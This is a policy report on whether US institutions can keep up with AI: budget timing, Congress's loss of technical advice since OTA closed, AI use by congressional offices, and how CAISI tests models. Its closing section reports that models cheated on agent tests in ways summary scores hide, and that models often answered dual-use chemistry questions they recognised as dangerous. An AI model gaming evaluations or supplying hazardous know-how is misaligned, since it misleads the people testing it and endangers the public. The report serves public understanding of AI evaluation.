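# Whether Washington can keep up with AI: the capacity of US policy bodies and the case for new think tanks and policy teams

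## Who makes AI policy in Washington and what they need to do it

Congress writes the laws and provides the money for United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and the president and federal agencies carry out the laws and settle much of the detail. Private organisations supply them with research, draft proposals and temporary staff, and also put political pressure on them. AI companies release markedly better models every few months, but an agency starts planning a year's budget about eighteen months before the year begins. Laws often take longer than that to pass, and recruiting a specialist is also slow.

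### The pace of the models and the pace of a budget

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and no model remains one for long. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compared two OpenAI models by the length of the software tasks they could finish. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could finish tasks that take a person about five minutes, while GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could finish tasks that take two hours and seventeen minutes. By May 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and its rival Anthropic had released Claude Mythos. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, judged the two models a significant jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own.

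The timetable for the fiscal year 2027 federal budget can be compared with the pace of AI releases. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. Under the schedule in the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025), agencies would have started planning for it in spring 2025, before GPT-5 existed. The president's request went to Congress in April 2026, and the Institute for Progress points out that officials had prepared it before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out. On 1 September, the House cleared a stopgap to keep the government open until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). By 30 November, two months into the fiscal year, neither chamber had finished the twelve annual spending bills, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations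 Committee, expected only another stopgap, until February or March.

A stopgap holds agencies at their existing funding levels, so any requested increase also has to wait unless Congress makes an exception. If Rounds is right, agencies will learn in spring 2027 how much they can spend on plans they began making in spring 2025. The first regular budget they could plan from the start with Mythos in mind is for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

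### How a programme gets its money

*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) explains that under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if a law allows it. In practice most programmes need two laws: an authorization, which sets up the programme, describes its duties and may set a spending ceiling, and an appropriation, which provides the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012), subject committees, such as the Senate's commerce committee, write authorizations, while each chamber's Appropriations Committee writes the spending bills. A programme's supporters therefore have to persuade two different groups of legislators.

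House rules forbid appropriations for anything that no law authorizes, but the rule is enforced only if a member objects, and the House can waive it. Once the president has signed an unauthorized appropriation, the agency can usually spend all of it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, has been funded this way. (It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. This report calls it CAISI throughout.) In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute urged Congress to pass a statute authorizing CAISI, which at the time had only an appropriation, partly to protect its mission from changes of administration.

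Agencies and the White House bargain over budget figures for most of a year before Congress sees them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget staff, usually sends agencies guidance in spring. Agencies submit their requests around September, OMB's examiners review them, and OMB then tells each agency what the president will request for it. The president must submit the whole budget by the first Monday in February, though the fiscal 2027 request came about two months late. After Congress passes an appropriation, OMB still has to release the money in portions before an agency can use it to sign contracts or hire staff.

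Estimates of the full budget cycle's length depend on which stages are counted. The U.S. Department of Education puts it at about 26 months, from first preparations to the end of the fiscal year. The Partnership for Public Service (2022), a non-profit that advises incoming officials, includes the final audit and estimates more than three years. Either way, an agency handles three budgets at once, spending one while it defends the next and plans a third.

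Money usually arrives late, but a determined official or committee can sometimes get it sooner. Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation mid-year for an unexpected need, and agency heads can move some money themselves. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 70 per cent of the main research account at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, is flexible.

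### What policy capacity consists of

Policy capacity is the legal authority, money, technical staff and procedures that a public body needs to make a sound decision and carry it out in time. Timing matters with AI because a correct finding about one model may be of little use once its successor is on sale.

Different people supply the different parts, so a body can have plenty of one and almost none of another. OpenAI and Anthropic credited CAISI's technical staff with finding weaknesses in their safeguards, yet according to Egan and colleagues, everything companies told the government about their models in November 2025 was voluntary. The White House science office has had the opposite problem. The law allows it up to four Senate-confirmed associate directors, but Blevins and Roan (2023), in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, found that all four posts had been filled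 at once for only about five of the office's first 45 years.

Procedures can slow even a well-funded department in ways that more money would not do much to fix. The Pentagon must sort its spending into research, procurement and maintenance, but modern software involves all three at once. The America First Policy Institute blames this sorting for routine delays of months in buying AI and other software, and for some cancellations.

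### Congress

Each House member has an allowance that pays for office staff, travel and mail. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $850 million for these allowances in fiscal 2026, the same as the year before and about $60 million below the request. That is a little under $2 million per office. Each office's staff must follow every subject the member votes on, including AI.

Committees do most of Congress's detailed legislative work, holding hearings, questioning officials and rewriting bills. The same proposal set aside $216.1 million for the staff of House committees. Members and committees can also turn to support agencies, which Congress funds in its own spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The Research Service writes briefings on request, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes, and the Congressional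 Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. None of the three specialises in technology as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995.

### The White House and the Commerce Department

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976 to give the president scientific and technical advice, also coordinates research policy across the agencies. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, the administration asked for $7.965 million for this small office in fiscal 2027, level with the two years before. The request covers 33 full-time posts, the same as the estimate for 2026 and up from 24 in 2025. Those staff cover AI as well as quantum computing, biotechnology and the rest of federal science.

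The office's actual headcount has usually been much higher because it borrows staff. According to Blevins and Roan, 71 people worked there in February 2020. Of these, 34 were civil servants on loan from other agencies, which typically keep paying them, and nine more were fellows or temporary appointees from outside the federal government. In October 2022 the office listed 136 staff, in a year when its own budget was expected to cover about 42 posts.

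Borrowed staff bring current knowledge and links to the agencies, but they eventually leave, and somebody else may be paying them. In 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had funded the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that helped pay the salaries of officials in the Biden administration, including at least two in the science office. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since these staff could shape policy in fields where Schmidt had investments. His philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, denied any undue influence. It called the office "chronically underfunded" and cited a clause in the office's founding law that requires the director to use outside personnel as fully as possible. Both sides have a point, and the dispute arises from the office's small budget.

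The National Cyber Director, also in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy, a job that now includes some work on AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes a centre where banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure would warn one another of AI-enabled attacks. The Institute for Progress expects the director's office to help the Department of Homeland Security run it.

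On 4 October 2026 President Trump added a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). A president can assemble such a group in a day, and its members have the rank to get decisions made, but any new statutory powers or appropriation would have to come from Congress.

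The Commerce Department does much of the hands-on technical work. Its standards institute, NIST, develops measurement methods for American industry and government. NIST received $1,847 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for $854 million for 2027, a cut of 54 per cent. About $663 million of the 2026 money went to one-time projects chosen by members of Congress; without them, the proposed cut is about 28 per cent. AI, which took only about 3 per cent of NIST's money in 2026, was one of the few areas due to grow, from $56 million to $73 million, with most of the increase meant for CAISI.

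### The organisations outside government

Think tanks are research organisations outside government that develop policy proposals and bring them to officials. Advocacy groups press for particular outcomes, and what they may do depends on their tax status. A charity may lobby only within limits and may not campaign for candidates, while a "social welfare" organisation may lobby freely and spend part of its money on elections. Advocates for some causes run one of each. CNAS states that it does no lobbying, which is stricter than the law requires.

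Policy fellowships place experts in government offices for a fixed term, often a year, and scientific societies or foundations frequently pay for them. Foundations also fund much of the other work on AI policy. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, for example, had support from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth.

Think tanks with quite different politics have concluded that the government is short of technical expertise in AI. The America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, holds that the government failed to foresee trends such as AI's demand for energy because it lacked "the staff, mandate, and technical capacity." The non-partisan Institute for Progress argues that policymakers need an expert team to track AI progress and that, for the most part, no such team exists. Egan and colleagues at CNAS, whose founders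 had served in Democratic administrations, see a problem in the government having the duty to protect national security while private companies have the technical knowledge.

The agreement is real but deserves limited weight. Think tanks exist to propose government action, and one that thought the present arrangements adequate would have little reason to publish a plan for changing them. The groups that agree also want the capacity for different purposes. The America First Policy Institute would use better forecasting partly to find regulations to remove before they hinder the industry. Egan and colleagues want the government ready to require testing and information from developers if voluntary cooperation fails. A stronger CAISI would suit both, but they would disagree about what it should recommend.

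### Slowness as a safeguard

An older view holds that government is supposed to move slowly. The Constitution requires a bill to pass two chambers elected on different cycles, and then lets the president veto it. Alexander Hamilton defended the veto in *Federalist* No. 73 (1788), arguing that preventing a number of bad laws makes up for losing a few good ones. Applied to AI, the argument is that a hurried legislature will write rules for current models, and that those rules will stay in force after the models have been replaced.

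Egan and colleagues, who support faster policy, accept that most early proposals to regulate AI must rest on projections, with little hard evidence. They treat the European Union's AI Act as a warning. They cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the act could reduce the productivity gains from AI by 15 per cent, and note that Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in the rules.

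Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues against waiting. In a speech about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, he told policymakers that the "luxury of deliberation" belongs to problems that develop slowly (Beall 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). On this view, every month of delay removes options. Egan and colleagues add that waiting can produce bad law, because a serious accident might set off a public backlash and sweeping restrictions. They compare this to the decades-long stall in American nuclear construction after Three Mile Island.

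The constitutional argument for letting Congress deliberate is weaker if the president makes policy in the meantime. In October 2023, without waiting for a statute, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make AI developers report to the government. Critics objected that he had stretched a defence power to cover peacetime regulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the reporting rules were both introduced and removed quickly, without a vote in Congress.

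The argument is also about lawmaking, and much of the delay in Washington has nothing to do with lawmaking. Government shutdowns and empty technical posts cause delay without improving anyone's deliberation, and agencies were facing their third funding lapse of 2026 as the December deadline approached. If anything, a Congress that wants to move carefully has more need of people who can explain what the models do. Egan and colleagues take a similar position. They want democratic institutions to work faster, and they reject going around them.

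## How Congress gets technical advice

Members of Congress usually get their first explanation of AI from their own staff, who can answer questions the same day but are mostly generalists. These aides may have to explain long drafts such as the Great American AI Act, a law on frontier models of nearly 270 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in draft in June 2026. Few have a technical background. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, describes aides who come for help with little more to go on than "my boss wants to do something on AI." Kornberg and Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, found in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023) that turnover was high and that only 2 per cent of congressional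 staff had doctorates.

An aide who is stuck can ask the staff of the committee in charge of the bill. They know the subject better and may have worked on earlier versions of the text. But they answer to the committee's chair or its senior minority member, so an office with no seat on the committee may have to wait, and the advice it gets will reflect what one party wants from the bill.

### Fewer staff than in 1994

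Committees also have fewer people to ask than they once did. The free-market R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress* reports that committee staff is 33 per cent below its 1994 level and support agency staff is 39 per cent below. The left-leaning Brennan Center also found declines, reporting that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) lost nearly 35 per cent of its staff between 1994 and 2015 and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) lost more than 27 per cent. The House Science Committee's staff shrank by nearly 45 per cent between 1994 and 2016.

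Most of this decline happened years ago. The Library of Congress, which houses CRS, had more than 5,000 staff in the early 1990s and now has about 3,100, but the number has barely changed since 2015, according to the acting librarian, Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*. Measuring from 1994 also makes the decline look larger than a later baseline would, because a new Republican majority began cutting Congress's own staff in 1995. Congress has therefore worked with a small staff for a generation. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81 per cent of senior congressional aides called access to good non-partisan expertise "very important", but 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had.

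### What CRS and GAO can do by a deadline

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions confidentially for any member or committee. It has about 400 policy analysts and lawyers to cover all of federal policy, according to Legis1, a congressional information service. CRS director Karen Donfried told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that when an office wants a fully cited memo at very short notice, CRS may call the aide, say there isn't enough time to write it, and ask what the member most urgently needs to know. The office then gets a shorter but accurate answer by its deadline.

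Some of the delay at CRS comes from its own practices. *Mix and Match*, an issue of the First Branch Forecast newsletter, which argues for a stronger Congress, reports that CRS sometimes waits for the Government Publishing Office to issue a document before analysing it, even when a committee has already posted the text. This can delay its work by anywhere from hours to weeks. The Congressional Budget Office, by contrast, starts from whatever official copy it can find. CRS also used to lend committees a specialist for the length of a bill, but it no longer does.

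GAO is best known for audits, but it also has a science and technology team that advises Congress. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), members of Congress can get a consultation in as little as 24 hours, for example to review a draft bill or prepare for a hearing. A two-page briefing called a Spotlight takes three months. Full technology assessments, which examine a technology in depth and set out policy options, take longer.

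An office with a vote next week can therefore use only GAO's consultations. GAO gave a little over 90 in 2024, across all branches of science, and Congress has 535 voting members. GAO's rules also give some requests priority over others. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, GAO's chief scientist and the leaders of its science team met with 15 committees but with the staff of only 39 individual members.

Aides in both parties trust the two agencies, which is rare in Washington. In one study that the Brennan Center describes, even the most ideological aides trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics.

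### Companies and other outside experts

Congress has no standing procedure for finding an independent expert, so aides rely on personal contacts or whoever testifies at hearings. Some offices have a technical fellow for a year. Improvised arrangements have sometimes worked well. In 2019 the House Natural Resources Committee put a draft environmental bill on a public comment platform and incorporated about half the comments into the final text. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists matched scientists with policymakers who had questions about Covid-19. Both efforts depended on somebody deciding to organise them, and neither became a permanent service.

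Companies are easier to reach. They have the models, test results and engineers, they employ people to brief Congress, and they charge nothing. Transformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though Google and Meta lobby on many subjects besides AI.

A company briefing can be accurate and still mislead, because the company chooses what to put in it. An aide without technical training has trouble spotting what is missing. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but earns its money from chip sales that Congress might restrict. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told." Rival companies provide some of this help, since each has reason to point out weaknesses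 in a competitor's case. They have much less reason to do so when the whole industry wants the same thing, such as a lighter testing requirement.

The Brennan Center gives the example of a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras along the US border, on which Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011. Boeing, the contractor, submitted testimony in 2007 that the fence would use "proven technology", although signs of technical trouble had appeared that year. Boeing had not tested the system adequately. It did not work properly, and the government cancelled it in 2011. A better-staffed Congress might not have stopped the project in 2007, but it would have had a source of technical advice other than Boeing.

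### The Office of Technology Assessment

For 23 years Congress had its own office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to study technologies and their likely effects. A committee chair would request a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, evenly split between the parties, had to approve it. OTA's staff then did the study with a panel of outside advisers from industry, universities and elsewhere. The requesting committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could have a summary.

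OTA produced about 750 reports this way, or about 33 a year, though counts that leave out minor publications are closer to 700. A large study could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. That is slightly less than the four companies above spent on lobbying in 2025.

In the 1980s and 1990s, while Congress was debating the Clean Air Act, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote a report on air pollution. It then provided modelling to the House and Senate committees drafting the law, so they could compare the effects of different versions of a provision before choosing one. Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director, told the Brennan Center that the advisers on OTA's panels had to help produce an impartial assessment and set aside their own interests.

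Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, wanted a smaller government. Cutting Congress's own budget was a way to show that Republicans were serious. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was small, few voters had heard of it, and Congress stopped its funding in 1995.

Critics also made the substantive complaint that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was slow. A full study often took more than a year and could arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform. OTA's defenders answered that its staff also gave quick advice, drawing on what they had learned from longer projects. The complaint has some force for AI, because a year-long study of one model would be out of date when it appeared. But a study of how to test models, or of who should pay when one causes damage, would stay relevant for longer.

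Critics' claim that OTA duplicated the work of CRS, GAO and the National Academies of Sciences looks weak in hindsight. GAO did not begin technology assessments until 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and it credits OTA with pioneering them. Congress would have had little reason to have GAO rebuild the service if other bodies had already been providing it.

Some conservatives also thought OTA was partisan, because its reports in the 1980s had doubted that President Reagan's proposed missile shield could work. Defenders pointed to its board, which was split evenly between the parties. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had served on the board, called OTA "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress." His board service meant he was not a detached witness, but as a Republican he had no obvious reason to defend an office that favoured Democrats. Even if a balanced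 board ensures that both parties agree to a study, one of them may dislike the findings, because an honest technical office will eventually report a serious flaw in a project that a president favours.

### GAO's science team as a replacement

GAO's science team is the closest thing Congress now has to OTA. GAO set it up in January 2019 with 49 staff. The team had grown to 129 by 2022 and 157 by August 2023, and in March 2025 GAO projected 175 for that year. Its staff hold 42 doctorates, in fields such as microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering. For AI, GAO has an Innovation Lab of 15 people who build data tools and help with its reports on the subject.

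Between 2019 and early 2025 the team published 32 technology assessments and 53 Spotlights. That is about 14 publications a year, well under half of OTA's rate, though comparing two-page Spotlights with long OTA studies doesn't mean much. Two of the six assessments published in 2024 dealt with generative AI, which produces text and images.

The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress chartered to advise on how government works, reviewed the support agencies in 2019. It found gaps in four services: short and medium-length reports, consultation, access to outside experts, and early warning about new technologies. GAO now says it has "substantially closed" them, in a report that the appropriations committees requested. This self-assessment rests mainly on counts of products and meetings, which do not show whether any member decided differently because of them. Kosar writes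 in Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but no full replacement for OTA.

Putting the scientists inside an audit agency has also exposed them to a dispute unrelated to science. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget law, and the White House budget office replies that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over it. In May 2026 House appropriators approved a spending bill for Congress that would have cut GAO's budget by about a quarter, or $200 million, to $611.9 million (House Appropriations Committee, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027*). The committee voted 33 to 27 against an amendment that would have given GAO more money, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senate Republicans instead drafted an increase to $860 million, Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. A cut as large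 as the House's would very likely have affected the science team, whatever members thought of its work.

### Germany's parliamentary office

Germany still has an office like the one Congress closed. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run it for the Bundestag, the German parliament, since 1990. Transformer credits the office with giving Germany one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

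The American record looks slower, but the gap is smaller than this suggests. GAO published a two-page Spotlight on generative AI at about the same time, in June 2023, and followed it with in-depth assessments in 2024. Early advice also does not necessarily influence law. The main AI law that applies in Germany is the European Union's AI Act, which the Bundestag did not write.

If anything, Congress needs such an office more than the Bundestag does. Kosar points out that civil servants develop much of the policy in a parliamentary system, while the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. German legislators can rely on a ministry's experts. Members of Congress can also ask federal agencies for help, but the agencies work for a president who may oppose the bill.

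### Proposals to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office is still authorized and lacks only funding. Congress could restart it by adding a single line to a spending bill.

Supporters of OTA have mostly tried to update the law first. In September 2019, Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, introduced a bill to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and revise its duties. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) shows that the bill died in committee. Tillis tried again in July 2023 with Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, while Representative Mark Takano sponsored a House version. The Senate bill was sent to the homeland security committee, and LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) lists no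 later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The sponsors answer some of the old complaints by promising an office that would be more responsive and accessible to members, according to *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*, from the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who co-wrote a 2018 paper with Kosar arguing for a new OTA, also thinks the old design would need to change, because OTA worked for committee chairs and committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s. Graves estimates that an equivalent office would cost close to $100 million a year today, more than twice OTA's last budget after adjusting for inflation. His figure is rough, but as an advocate he has little reason to exaggerate the cost.

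Congress has alternatives to creating a new agency. The National Academy of Public Administration considered one in 2019 but recommended strengthening GAO and CRS instead and adding a small advisory office alongside them. The Brennan Center proposed a hub inside GAO's science team that would find outside experts for members and screen them for conflicts of interest. Both plans would cost less than $100 million and could start sooner than a new agency, though the hub would share GAO's political troubles.

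### Why Congress has not paid

Congress decides how much to spend on its own staff. The law requires the president to include Congress's budget request in the federal budget unchanged, and Congress then votes on the money. The legislative branch takes about 0.4 per cent of the budget that Congress sets each year, a share that has stayed roughly level since 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of this money goes to security and buildings. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would give the Capitol Police $965 million, about $100 million more than GAO.

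Kosar's explanation is that voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more, even those who know what their offices lack. Members have not dared to raise their own pay since 2009. A neutral technical office has the further problem that its benefits are spread across 535 members, while its findings can embarrass a particular party or committee chair. Hiring another aide gives a chair somebody loyal, whereas voting for OTA produces reports that the other side may quote.

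The evidence that expert advice makes members of Congress more effective is suggestive at best. The Brennan Center cites a study in which bills that used the language of research were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee. The sponsors of those bills may have been better organised or had better staff, so the figure does not show that the research helped the bills advance.

A spending deal in December 2026 suggests that money is not the main obstacle. On 8 December appropriators released a stopgap bill for most of the government that included full-year funding for Congress (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The bill still had to pass both chambers. Nehls (2026) reports in *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* that it would raise House members' office allowances from $850 million to $1.075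 billion. The new total is about $2.4 million per office. House committees would get nearly $320 million, up from $216 million in the House's first draft. The Senate's position prevailed on GAO, which would get $861 million.

The increase in House office allowances alone is more than twice what Graves thinks a new OTA would cost. Democrats take over the House in January 2027 and want staff to investigate the administration, which may explain some of the new funding. Members could still use some of the money to hire technical staff. But each hire would work for only one office or committee, and the agencies that serve all of Congress did less well. The bill leaves out the roughly $5 million that the Library of Congress requested for an AI system to support CRS.

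### Whether AI can fill the gap

The Library wanted that system because CRS cannot keep up with bill summaries. Twelve analysts write the summaries that appear beside bills on Congress's website, and thousands of bills have a late summary or none. On 25 June 2026 Donfried told the House Administration Committee that CRS had tried six AI products on about 1,000 bills, and that almost none of the summaries they produced were good enough to publish. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that less than 3 per cent met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. First Branch Forecast adds that staff had reviewed 3,000 summaries, so fewer than about 90 passed.

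The Committee on House Administration confirms in its published highlights of the hearing that six models failed, but it gives no other figures. The two press accounts agree on the number of bills and roughly on the result, but neither explains how CRS ran the test. Three thousand summaries of 1,000 bills is an average of three per bill, so the reviewers cannot have compared all six products on every bill.

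The result reflects the performance of old software, although several members at the hearing took it as a verdict on AI in general. Donfried said CRS had used the free versions of popular products, and the written testimony placed the testing in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. FedScoop describes a two-year test, but Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) supports the earlier date, since CRS was already working with five models in March 2024. If that date is right, the newest model in the test was at least 21 months old at the time of the hearing, and all six came before GPT-5. The 3 per cent figure is therefore very weak evidence of what a paid model could do in December 2026.

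CRS also set a demanding test. A bill often amends an existing law by striking some words and inserting others, so a proper summary has to explain how the law would change as well as what the bill contains. A model that sees only the bill may not have enough information to do this. A summary with one serious error fails in the same way as one that is wrong throughout. For an office with a backlog, a more useful measure would be how long an analyst needs to correct an AI draft compared with writing a summary from scratch, but neither account of the hearing includes this measure.

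There is little other evidence. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* describes a preliminary test in which AI systems sorted policy claims into six grades of truthfulness and were right between 48 and 54 per cent of the time. That is far better than guessing but far too low to rely on. However, RAND tested the systems without adapting them to the task, and such results go out of date about as fast as CRS's did.

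CRS plans to spend twelve months of fiscal 2027 comparing five newer tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. If it keeps to that timetable, it will report around September 2027 on models that their makers have probably replaced. Running the same 1,000 bills through each major release would be cheaper and more useful, since the reviewers already know what a good answer looks like. CRS has requested $1.6 million a year for five data scientists and AI developers who could do this work.

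CRS offers members confidentiality as well as accuracy. Its staff promise that nobody will learn what members asked, and free chatbots are unsuitable for confidential material. The need for confidentiality was a large part of the case for giving the Library its own system, for which it had requested $5.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). For now, CRS is considering smaller uses, such as a tool that identifies bills about to reach a vote so that its analysts can summarise those first.

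Some members of Congress and their offices already use AI in their work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Senator Tommy Tuberville questions ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives across Alabama, and that Representative Mike Flood consulted a chatbot while working on a housing bill. Representative Keith Self's office built its own tool to summarise bills. In June an amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Current models can probably give an aide a better first explanation of a technical bill than a colleague could, and within minutes. AI may therefore already have closed much of the gap in how quickly Congress gets technical advice.

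Chatbots do less to provide advice that both parties trust. Two offices can ask two chatbots the same question and get different facts, whereas a CRS memo or an OTA report gave both parties the same starting point. An aide who asks ChatGPT or Claude about AI regulation is also relying on a product from a company that lobbies on the subject. Nobody at the June hearing produced evidence that this slants the answers, but Congress has no staff whose job is to check whether they are slanted.

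The new tools also create more work for the few specialists Congress has. Members' offices now send AI-written bills to the House's legislative counsel, the lawyers who turn policy ideas into legal text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) warns that experts who spend their days checking such drafts for errors have less time to discuss with members what the law should do. The December bill would give the legislative counsel's office another $5 million.

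## How the government tests AI models and what that costs

CAISI tests AI models for the federal government, mainly to learn whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It had about $15 million for the work in fiscal 2026. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that everything the administration has asked of CAISI would cost $84 million a year. Funding proposed in congressional bills and drafts ranges from $10 million to $100 million.

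### One office, three names

Under the Biden administration, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to focus on national security risks and foreign AI. The next month, the AI Action Plan gave it a long list of tasks, though only as recommendations. By late October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

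CAISI has a new name but seems to be continuing the testing and research it began under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which cites two people familiar with the office. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its official duties as evaluating models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", checking foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system) and helping industry write voluntary standards.

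CAISI must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Two of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March concerned spreading American AI at home and abroad. The center therefore has to promote American AI while looking for its faults, which is one reason some lawmakers want to move CAISI.

### Getting hold of a model

CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it must negotiate an agreement before it can test an unreleased American model. Its 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Testing before release is the most useful of these because the company still has time to fix what the testers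 find.

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anybody with enough computing power can run the models. The government can therefore examine them without the developer's consent, which it needs to examine an unreleased American model. CAISI evaluated one of these Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

### Designing the test

CAISI needs a test that measures something officials care about. It worked with Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, on a benchmark (a standardised test for AI) called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts put together 600 questions about procedures that could have harmless or dangerous uses, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

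Scale then gave the test to about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. Models often identified that a question could have a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, though the researchers had expected them to.

If the 600 questions are a fair sample of the subject, a score of 67 per cent has a margin of error of about four points either way from chance alone, so a model that scores 65 may be just as capable. The score also doesn't directly measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. That requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

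The test questions must also stay secret. A model trained on them can score well without having the skill being tested, so Scale kept the DualChem data private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) reports that a separate NIST programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, also grades models on data that developers have not seen.

Good tests take time. Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025 and published DualChem twenty months later. CAISI had other work during that time, but several generations of models came out in the interim.

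### Finding out what the model can really do

Testers who ask a model each question only once will usually underestimate its ability. Performance depends increasingly on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and more attempts. The Institute for Progress explains that testers have to try different set-ups to find the most effective one, and every attempt uses computing power.

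Testing has no clear end point. If a model fails to break into a test network, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right set-up. A failure is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a success is of danger, and a team with little time or computing power will tend to overstate how safe models are.

Testers then have to read the record of what the model did, which can include hundreds of pages of chain of thought, the working notes a model writes as it goes. They check whether the model solved each problem properly or just tried every possible answer, and whether any failures were due to faulty questions. CAISI's research blog has covered models cheating on tests of AI agents, and a summary score would not reveal that cheating.

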